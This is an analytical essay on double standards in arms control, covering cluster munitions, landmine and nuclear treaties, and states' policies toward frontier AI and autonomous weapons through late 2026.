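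The administration had a strong practical argument. Ukraine was firing ordinary shells faster than its allies could make them, Russia had used cluster munitions since the invasion began, and Ukraine wanted to fire them on its own land, which it would have to clear afterwards. Ukraine also promised in writing not to fire them in urban areas where civilians lived. American officials later said Ukraine had kept to the limits, according to Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions*.

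Pentagon officials said the shells for Ukraine would have a failure rate of no more than 2.35 per cent. Britain had given a similar figure for the M85, a newer design with a self-destruct mechanism, but its failure rate in Lebanon was about five times higher. The Pentagon's figure therefore deserved little trust, though Ukraine may have judged the risk worth taking even at the higher rate.

In August 2026 the State Department told Congress it was ready to let Türkiye transfer almost 50,000 more cluster munitions to Ukraine. They contain over 10 million bomblets. Most of the bomblets are in artillery shells that the United States took out of service in 1994, and others are in 2,524 M26 rockets. Britain destroyed 43,692 rockets of the same type. The department said that Türkiye wanted to shed old stock and that Ukraine already had similar munitions. Human Rights Watch objected that "dumping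 obsolete cluster munitions" into a war would foreseeably harm civilians. According to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara 'incompetence' exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*, Congress did not object within its 15 days, and the parties were still negotiating. One of the companies arranging the deal is from Bulgaria, which belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

The United States has also hardened its position at the UN. The General Assembly has voted every year since 2015 on a resolution supporting the convention. In December 2025 the United States voted against it for the first time, joined only by Russia, while 138 states voted in favour, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Three months earlier the Pentagon signed a three-year contract for Israel to make cluster munitions and deliver them to the United States.

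### The treaties under pressure

By September 2026 the cluster munition convention had 112 members, and monitors had not confirmed any use, production or transfer by a member since it joined. Among non-members, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine had recently used the weapon. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Eighteen countries, none of them members, still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Monitors found new production in countries including Poland and Romania, which had refused to endorse the Oslo Declaration.

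On 6 March 2025, Lithuania, which had endorsed the declaration, became the first member to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament had approved the withdrawal the previous July in response to public insecurity over Russia's war in Ukraine. At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2025). A paper for the convention's September review conference in Laos used milder language, describing the withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty that the treaty allows (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

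The Mine Ban Treaty has lost more members. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn, citing the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukraine could not follow them because, under the treaty, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. It instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text also does not permit, and monitors have found that it has been using mines. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, and the treaty still binds 162 countries.

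The states leaving mainly argue that the treaty binds them but not Russia, which never joined and has laid mines widely in Ukraine. Estonia and its neighbours have few troops and little territory to retreat into, and minefields can slow an attack until allies arrive. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to use new weapons. This resembles the American argument about Korea, except that the threat comes from a country that has recently invaded a neighbour.

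Opponents answer that antipersonnel mines are decades old and give only a marginal military advantage, while they harm mainly civilians, who made up 84 per cent of the 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded munitions recorded in 2025. They also fear that states will leave other agreements. Human Rights Watch (2025) asked whether the treaties on chemical weapons and cluster munitions would be next, and Lithuania had left the convention on cluster munitions by then.

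Landmine casualty figures are weaker evidence about Finland or Estonia because many of the casualties are in Myanmar and Syria, where forces laid mines without records or fences. A disciplined army defending its own border could mark its minefields and clear them later. But maps go out of date once the fighting moves, and drones in Ukraine have been dropping mines on ground that no engineer has surveyed. The military case for anti-personnel mines is also uncertain, because in Ukraine they have slowed attacks mostly in combination with artillery, drones and anti-tank mines, none of which the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits.

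Article 21 of the cluster munition convention, which allows members to take part in joint operations with non-members, may have made leaving easier. The negotiators wrote it so that American allies could join, but it also means a state can leave and have the weapon without losing its allies' troops. Germany, a member, is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, and the clause lets its soldiers serve beside the Lithuanian army even though Lithuania is no longer bound by the convention.

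Finland and Poland each destroyed about a million mines after joining the Mine Ban Treaty. Both now plan to produce new ones, as does Lithuania.

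## Do other states punish a double standard?

Fear of looking hypocritical helped persuade the United States to give up toxins and left Britain unable to defend the M85 in public. In both cases officials were reacting to actual or expected embarrassment. It is harder to show that other governments go further and withhold something a possessor state wants.

Some argue that a state loses the power to persuade others to forgo a weapon if it builds that weapon itself. Building it suggests that the weapon is worth having and that the state may not keep its side of a bargain. Doing so also offends governments that have kept theirs. Sceptics reply that governments decide about weapons by looking at their enemies, allies and budgets. They say a government that complains of a double standard has usually made up its mind already, and cites hypocrisy because it sounds more respectable than the real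 reason.

Both sides can explain why governments complain, but they predict different responses when a possessor changes its behaviour. If the complaints are sincere, cooperation should rise as the possessor disarms and fall when it breaks its promises, whereas if they are excuses, cooperation should stay about the same. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers the best test, because its nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate on disarmament and nearly every country has belonged to it for decades.

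### The bargain of 1968

In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments under what conditions they would give up the right to nuclear weapons. *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow 2014) reports that most of the 62 that answered wanted their neighbours to give it up too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met that condition for its members, because those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep theirs, but Article VI commits the parties to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, without setting a date.

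The states without weapons had one strong means of pressure. The treaty ran for only 25 years, partly because they feared the possessors would lose interest in disarming once it was in force. In 1995 the members had to decide whether to extend it, and many wanted to make the extension depend on progress towards disarmament. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of that conference, the American delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states and won an indefinite extension without conditions. The possessors did promise to complete, by 1996, a treaty banning all nuclear tests. They did so, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force.

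No state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in protest. North Korea, the only state to withdraw, did so to build a bomb. According to Kaplow, the share of members with a full inspection agreement in force rose from 55 per cent in 1995 to 87 per cent in 2010. This seems to support those who doubt that states punish a double standard, although cooperation might have grown faster if the US Senate had approved the test ban.

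### Does disarmament win cooperation?

The fullest analysis of the question is *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf. He called the idea that disarmament by nuclear-armed states affects other states' cooperation on nonproliferation the "linkage hypothesis". He set out how security, bargaining within the treaty, norms, domestic politics and psychology could create or prevent such a link, and compared the arguments, but didn't test the hypothesis on new data.

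A nuclear-armed state's arsenal could encourage proliferation directly, by leading another state to build its own weapons, or indirectly, if states that don't want the bomb refuse to help enforce the rules against those that do. Critics of this hypothesis mostly say there is no link. Some expect American cuts to have the opposite effect, because allies might doubt that the United States would defend them and so build their own weapons.

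Knopf concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for the treaty, though probably only modestly. He reasoned that neither side's argument holds everywhere, so some link between disarmament and nonproliferation must exist in some places, according to a summary in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013). Indian officials, for example, often cited China's bomb as a reason for their own. But this is weak evidence that states punish hypocrisy. China did not join the treaty until 1992, so it had broken no promise to disarm when India first tested, and India would have feared Chinese weapons whatever China had promised.

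Knopf's argument about fairness bears more directly on hypocrisy. The nuclear powers have asked the treaty's other members to accept new duties, such as the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Psychologists find that people who feel unfairly treated may refuse to cooperate even when refusing harms them, and Knopf thinks governments may do the same. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil ruled out further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear powers moved towards disarmament. Its complaint may have been sincere, but it also had a commercial reason to refuse, because it enriches uranium with centrifuges whose design it wants to keep from inspectors.

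Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, compared the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with other states' efforts to get nuclear weapons, their sensitive nuclear exports and their votes on proliferation in the Security Council. He found no statistical relationship between arsenal size and any of the three.

This is good evidence that cutting warheads does not, by itself, win cooperation. It is weaker evidence about whether states punish hypocrisy. Before 1968 there was no promise to disarm, so a large arsenal was not hypocritical. Every country also faces the same American arsenal in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that changed that year. Knopf had already objected that other states pay less attention to totals than to signs that nuclear-armed states mean to keep some weapons forever. He thought American ratification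 of the test ban would be an especially strong signal, but the United States has never ratified it, so the effect of ratification cannot be measured.

Kaplow studied whether treaty members copy one another's cheating, using data on which members had a nuclear weapons programme in each year from 1968 to 2010. A member was more likely to have a programme when the number of members with one had risen over the previous three years, even after allowing for wealth, recent wars, nuclear rivals and alliances with a nuclear power. In his simplest model, each additional violator roughly doubled the odds. The effect appeared only once about a quarter of the members had accepted substantial inspections. Before that, governments could learn little from a clean record because nobody would have caught a cheat.

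Kaplow left out the five possessors because the treaty permits their weapons. His result suggests that states react when others break a shared promise, but it doesn't show how they react to possessors who never made that promise. The result also rests on few cases, since only nine states had a weapons programme while they were members. His count of violators, as he defines it, includes the state whose decision he is trying to explain, so a new programme would raise both the count and the outcome, exaggerating the effect.

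### Three conferences without agreement

Members review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a final document. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the possessors' resistance to serious disarmament talks. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said the possessors were wrong to assume that others would keep their obligations regardless, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

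But the states without weapons did not block agreement at the conferences to punish the possessors. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In 2026 the main dispute was over a line saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) also reports that the five possessors worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, though they disagreed about almost everything else. The passages dropped from the draft included a statement that indefinite extension of the treaty does not mean indefinite possession of the weapons. Six countries that campaign for disarmament, including Brazil and Egypt, complained afterwards that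 the possessors had been less flexible than everyone else.

Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, tested whether the two groups were drifting apart. They used a program that places each government on a scale from stressing non-proliferation to stressing disarmament, based on the words in its conference statements, and found little sign of a widening gap. But governments can lose patience without changing their speeches, and there are signs of lost interest. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* describes smaller delegations in 2026 and only four ministers giving opening statements.

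Some frustrated governments instead started a separate process, which produced a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. In 2017, 122 states voted for it, and it came into force in 2021. No state with nuclear weapons has joined. The nuclear-armed states have lost some control over what other governments call acceptable, but the ban has not led any of them to give up a warhead.

### Britain's right to bomb

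The Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 and spent much of its time on aircraft. In March 1933 Britain presented a complete draft treaty, which would have limited each of the largest air forces to 500 aircraft. Article 34 of the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933) would have banned aerial bombing altogether, "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". Britain used aircraft to control parts of Iraq, Aden and the north-west frontier of India, where they were cheaper than soldiers. In April the prime minister promised Parliament that the government would keep the exception (Hansard, 1933).

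The article passed its first reading in May, but the exception "produced a storm", according to Papers Past's *To Abolish Bombing*, a press report from Geneva. Delegates asked sarcastically why people in remote regions should enjoy a fruit of civilisation that those nearer the capital would be denied. A New Zealand editorial, reprinted in Papers Past's *Aerial Armament*, replied that the frontier tribes knew no law but force.

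The exception for frontier bombing probably did not destroy the conference. Germany walked out that October during a quarrel over how far it might rearm. A plan that the conference's president took to Paris the following year still allowed frontier bombing, and Time reported that the French foreign minister, whose country had a large bomber force, was not impressed. Britain had also restrained itself by postponing work on new heavy bombers after it proposed that no military aircraft should weigh more than three tons empty. In 1935 the air minister, Lord Londonderry, admitted that this had left the country backward in heavy bombers (Hansard, 1935). In the same speech he said that he had had the "utmost difficulty" in keeping the bomber for the frontiers.

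Britain's exception for its own bombing exposed it to criticism when it later protested against the bombing of cities in Spain and China. *Der Angriff*, a Nazi newspaper, accused it of monstrous hypocrisy because it was still bombing villages in India. The Spectator's *The Right to Bomb* (1938) called the comparison grossly unjust, since the Royal Air Force gave 48 hours' warning, but said the practice weakened the "sincerity and authority" of British appeals. A Nazi paper would have found some other charge, and German aircraft would have gone on bombing Spain whatever Britain did in India. The accusation mattered more to readers in Britain and neutral countries. The villagers being bombed, who had no delegates in Geneva, suffered most from the exception.

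### India's test

In April 1954, a month after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru asked the nuclear powers for a "standstill agreement" on tests. India kept campaigning, and in 1963 it was among the first to sign a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. It called this a peaceful explosion, of the kind that American and Soviet engineers were studying for digging canals and mines. India used this label to exempt its test from the standard it had campaigned for, as Britain later tried to do with the M85. The test broke no treaty, because the 1963 ban allowed underground tests and India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

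Countries that had helped India's nuclear program punished it for its nuclear test. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and Canada cut off nuclear aid within days. The main exporters of nuclear technology then began meeting to agree on common rules, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India had trouble buying fuel and reactors abroad until 2008, when the group exempted it from the rules. The stricter export rules also affected developing countries that had not tested a nuclear device.

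India's suppliers objected to the misuse of a reactor, and would have objected just as strongly if Nehru had never mentioned a test ban. The contradiction seems to have done little harm to India's standing as a campaigner. In 1993 it joined the United States in sponsoring the UN resolution that called for a complete test ban. Three years later it opposed the finished treaty, partly because the nuclear powers would not set a date for their own disarmament. India had made that complaint since the 1960s, but it was also convenient, since American satellites had spotted preparations for another Indian test in late 1995 and India exploded several more devices in 1998.

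### What people say and what they think

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a government's objection is sincere, and opinion researchers have a similar problem. Someone who tells a pollster that chemical weapons are always wrong may believe it, or may be embarrassed to say anything else. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, call the second kind of person an insincere norm-holder and ran three experiments on Americans to find out how many there are.

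The researchers used a list experiment, which splits people into two groups at random. The first group sees a list of harmless statements, and each person says how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second group does the same with a list that adds one sensitive statement, for example that the country should be willing to use chemical weapons. Suppose the first group agrees with 2.00 statements on average and the second with 2.25. Because the groups were chosen at random, the difference means that about 25 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. The researchers can't tell which statements any one person agrees with, unless that person agrees with all of them or none.

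Blair and his colleagues compared such estimates with answers to a direct question and found that between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans hide their real view on using chemical weapons. In the round figures given by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), about 10 per cent openly support using the weapons in war and another 15 per cent support it privately. About one in six of those who do not openly support it therefore support it privately.

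These experiments measured Americans' opinions about using a weapon. They don't show whether people in other countries resent American double standards, much less whether their governments would act on that resentment. Ministers know things the public doesn't, and they have alliances to protect. The experiments do show that more people can oppose a weapon publicly than privately. Those who privately support the weapon help uphold the rule against it as long as they keep quiet. But if a war made it respectable to speak up, support for the rule could fall faster than ordinary polls would suggest.

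### When hypocrisy is expensive

A state that builds a weapon in secret faces no penalty for hypocrisy until someone exposes it, and then other states also hold its denials against it. This is consistent with Kaplow's finding that cheating spreads only where inspections are strong. A state that builds openly faces the consequences during the negotiation, when others can mock the exception it wants or ask for one of their own, as Britain found in 1933.

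The wording of the promise also matters. Britain's promise on cluster munitions had a deadline, but Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has none, so the nuclear powers can always say they are still working on disarmament. The non-nuclear states that signed knew the terms were unequal and mostly keep them anyway. When they push back, they usually refuse the next request, such as wider inspections, because they would lose more by leaving a treaty that also restrains their neighbours.

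Even a justified complaint has little effect if the injured state has nothing to withhold. Canada could withhold reactors and fuel from India, and India felt the loss. The states without nuclear weapons had a vote on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they gave up that leverage in 1995 by agreeing to extend it indefinitely. Many of them also depend on a nuclear-armed state for protection. Japan was worried enough about the spread of nuclear weapons to study in secret whether to build its own, and its officials warned Washington that more Indian tests or a Chinese build-up might lead it to do so. They made no such threat about the American arsenal, which protected Japan.

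## Which states now build advanced AI while calling for limits on it?

Most governments that campaign against nuclear weapons have none. By contrast, China is the most prominent campaigner for limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and also one of its two leading builders. Companies rather than armies develop nearly all of these models, so a government's conduct shows mainly in what it funds, what it lets companies release and what it stops them from selling abroad.

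### China's campaign and China's models

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain "under human control". It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a reference to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

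The Chinese government was pushing AI development hard in the same years. In January 2025 it set up a fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) to invest in AI companies. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted an "AI Plus" plan with a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released powerful models that anyone can download.

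None of China's proposals would cap the size of a model or delay its training. Similarly, its 2023 domestic rules exempt research and development that the public can't use, though they require companies to assess the safety of many AI services before offering them to the public. China's dual posture is therefore mild, since it wants rules for how people use and supervise AI while continuing to build AI systems. The Geneva Protocol likewise banned the use of poison gas but not its production.

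The releases are harder to reconcile with the campaign, because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Keeping it under human control is then up to whoever has a copy. Chinese officials could answer that open release lets poorer countries share the technology, which is another aim of their campaign. But they have not said what "human control" would require of a developer, so it would be hard to show that China had broken its own standard. Britain's Oslo promise on cluster munitions was just as vague, but it had a deadline.

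China also stands to gain from the campaign, because it trails the United States in advanced chips and a global rule against technological monopolies would hurt Washington more than Beijing. Its concern about control can still be sincere, since a government that supervises its own internet so closely has good reason to fear software it can't supervise. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media attribute self-interest to Washington too, saying it wanted a dialogue because it feared that Beijing was getting ahead. They also say that more restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

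### An American president against limits

On 24 September 2026, the day he received Xi at the White House, President Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this to mean that he would keep opposing guardrails. Xi told him in public that the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. When asked about regulation, Trump named the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

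Trump's officials take the same line. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control". The administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is beating China. On this evidence, the United States has no dual posture on frontier AI, because it builds the technology and says it wants to stay ahead, but does not ask others to accept limits that would also bind it.

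Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of the machines used to make them. Trump loosened the rules in December 2025, when he let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. His administration tightened them again just before he met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

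These controls are international limits on AI that Washington campaigned for, but they restrict only its rival, China. The naval treaties between the world wars were unequal, but they also capped American ships. American officials can defend the controls without contradicting themselves because they never claim that everyone should stop building advanced AI. China objects that the controls are unfair, and it can cite them in reply whenever Washington proposes a common rule.

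American and Chinese companies plan to spend far more on AI than either government has spent on talks. OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025 that they planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. A month later Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, over three years. These were company plans rather than government budgets, but both governments openly encouraged them.

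### The September agreement

While Trump was rejecting limits, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was negotiating with Beijing. Trump had visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments announced channels for dialogue there. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the "uncertain promise" of these channels. Fudan University (2026), whose Shanghai centre studies AI governance, was more hopeful and thought the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework. On the weekend before Xi's return visit, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

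Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes or paraphrases the fact sheet's wording on AI. The Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists eight points, the seventh of which covers AI.

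| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
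| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed, and "AI" throughout |

The substance is nearly identical, which suggests that officials agreed on it beforehand. The disagreement over the name may matter later. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, which some campaigners want to ban before anyone builds it. If a government calls all AI "super intelligence", a promise about "SI" could apply to all AI or to none.

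Neither government promised to limit anything. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which helped two governments manage a crisis without restricting their weapons. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts there valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

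Chinese officials then described a little more agreement than the list contains. In China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two sides "can" continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*. Two days later the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two leaders had agreed to do so, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Joint prevention of misuse is not among the eight points. The leaders may have agreed to it orally, or Wang may have presented Xi's proposal as an agreement.

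### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, and Xi again called for human control and for the two countries to work together on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) likewise presented the two approaches as opposites.

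Yet the leaders reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" the same day. Trump said that they had talked about superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed a definition. Trump's positions are compatible if he objects only to rules made by many countries and would accept a few that he makes with Xi. Kratsios's statement fits that reading, since it welcomes dialogue and rejects global governance.

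The most specific claim came a day later, on 20 November, when Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The claim rests on his own statement, and he counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip.

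Reports differ on how far the agreement goes. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bessent referring to "any" military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower understanding, that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The difference matters for weapons already in use, such as warship guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. A rule requiring human involvement in "any" decision would forbid automatic firing unless switching the gun on counts as involvement, in which case the rule would forbid very little.

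In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden reached an earlier understanding that was narrower and firmer. They affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. If Bessent's account is right, the United States is now asking for a limit on how armies use AI while funding more military AI. That limit has no agreed meaning and restricts no weapon that either country is building.

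### Britain and the European Union

Britain used to promote both the development of frontier AI and caution about it more clearly than it does now. At a summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also founded an institute to test the models. The declaration set no limits, but Britain was plainly campaigning for caution about a technology it wanted its own companies to develop.

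Britain's Labour government, elected in 2024, had promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. In January 2025 it published a plan to increase publicly owned AI computing power twentyfold by 2030. A month later, at the AI summit in Paris, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the final statement. British officials complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security, whereas American officials thought it went too far. Still, from then on Britain was known more for building and testing AI than for asking others to accept limits.

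The EU restricts AI through its own laws rather than by appealing to other governments. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then assess the dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The rules apply to European companies such as France's Mistral, as well as American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. The EU is also investing in AI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for it, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in France.

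The EU's conduct on AI largely matches its words. It lets companies, including its own, build large models if they meet certain duties. However, its AI Act does not apply to AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. European states that want rules for military AI have to seek them elsewhere, and some of these states are buying the weapons that such rules would cover.

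### What China would ban in war

China's policy of building advanced AI while calling for limits on it is clearest on autonomous weapons. In April 2018 it told the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that it wanted a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its diplomats explained that the ban should cover using these weapons but not developing them.

The definition in China's position paper that month narrowed the ban further. It covered only weapons that are lethal, act without human control through their whole task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed what people expect. Few commanders would want a weapon that they can't stop and that might kill their own troops. In 2022 China used the same five features to define "unacceptable" systems and called for other autonomous weapons to remain within the laws of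 war. The ban would not cover a drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch. It would restrict China as little as the ban on undetectable fragments restricted Western governments.

The People's Liberation Army has made "intelligentised" warfare an official goal, and at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it displayed robot vehicles, large unmanned submarines and drones designed to fly beside piloted fighters. The Chinese proposal permits all of this. If another country were the first to use a weapon that the proposal forbids, China would have the research to follow quickly.

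A reasonable argument for banning only use is that a ban on development would be hard to define and even harder to check, because much of the software that lets a weapon find a target also helps an ordinary drone navigate. But a ban on use gives other armies little reassurance if a software update can switch the same drone from human approval to full autonomy.

### The United States and Russia

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that choose and attack targets on their own if senior officials approve them. That February, the United States launched a voluntary political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries eventually endorsed. In Geneva, it joined Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South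 Korea in proposing draft articles that mostly restated existing law. Six months after launching the declaration, the United States announced Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years.

Under Biden, the United States did have a dual posture. It proposed rules that its own programmes already met and that competed with the stricter ones other governments wanted, a form of deflection British and American diplomats had also used on napalm and landmines. Trump's administration has mostly dropped the campaign and kept the programmes. It asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 budget year. In late 2025 it voted with Russia against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, although the United States had supported the first such resolution in 2023. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments at a summit on military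 AI in Spain signed its declaration, but the United States and China did not.

Russia's diplomacy is consistent with its weapons programs. It argues that existing law is enough, opposes new binding rules, and develops and uses drones with growing autonomy in Ukraine. Israel is also consistent, since it builds such weapons and opposes a treaty. Critics can still call both positions dangerous.

### Geneva, November 2026

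UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. The CCW's review conference in November was the obvious place to start them, but the preparations had gone badly. In September an expert group adopted a report that the United States and Russia had weakened line by line, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference.

Seven countries, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wanted a binding treaty within a year. According to Løvold, only about a dozen governments backed that deadline, while a clear majority supported a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. None of the seven is a leading producer of autonomous weapons, so the campaign's leaders gave up little by asking for a ban. The majority behind the slower plan, however, depended on governments that buy or make such weapons.

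By Thursday evening the main parts of the 2028 plan were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. On Friday the draft became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and then an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The talks ended just before five on Saturday morning with a promise to "elaborate" an instrument, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report.

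Accounts differ over who blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, blames Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames both American and Russian opposition, as Løvold does. Russia objected most loudly and for longest, which let the United States get the result it wanted with less damage to its reputation. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others would focus on its shortcomings. Governments now have until 2028 for further talks.

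China did not obstruct the UN talks on "killer robots". The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and did not mention China.

### European buyers who want rules

France and Germany have proposed that governments ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. Five other European countries joined the proposal in 2022. France and Germany also fund weapons that would be regulated but not banned. Germany, for example, has been ordering strike drones from companies that advertise AI guidance for the final approach to a target, with a person approving the attack.

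The sponsoring states build weapons that they also campaign to restrict, and their proposed definition contains an exemption like the one France won for its sensor-guided shells. Their proposal is more demanding than China's because it would restrict weapons that armies might want and impose duties on the weapons it allows. Whether it would bind the sponsors themselves depends on what counts as human control when one operator approves the targets of fifty drones at once.

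Britain's position is closer to the old American one. It says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, and it has long argued that existing law is sufficient. Alongside its 2025 defence review, it announced plans to spend more than £4 billion on autonomous systems. This spending conflicts less with its diplomacy than the M85 did, because Britain has campaigned for responsible use rather than a ban.

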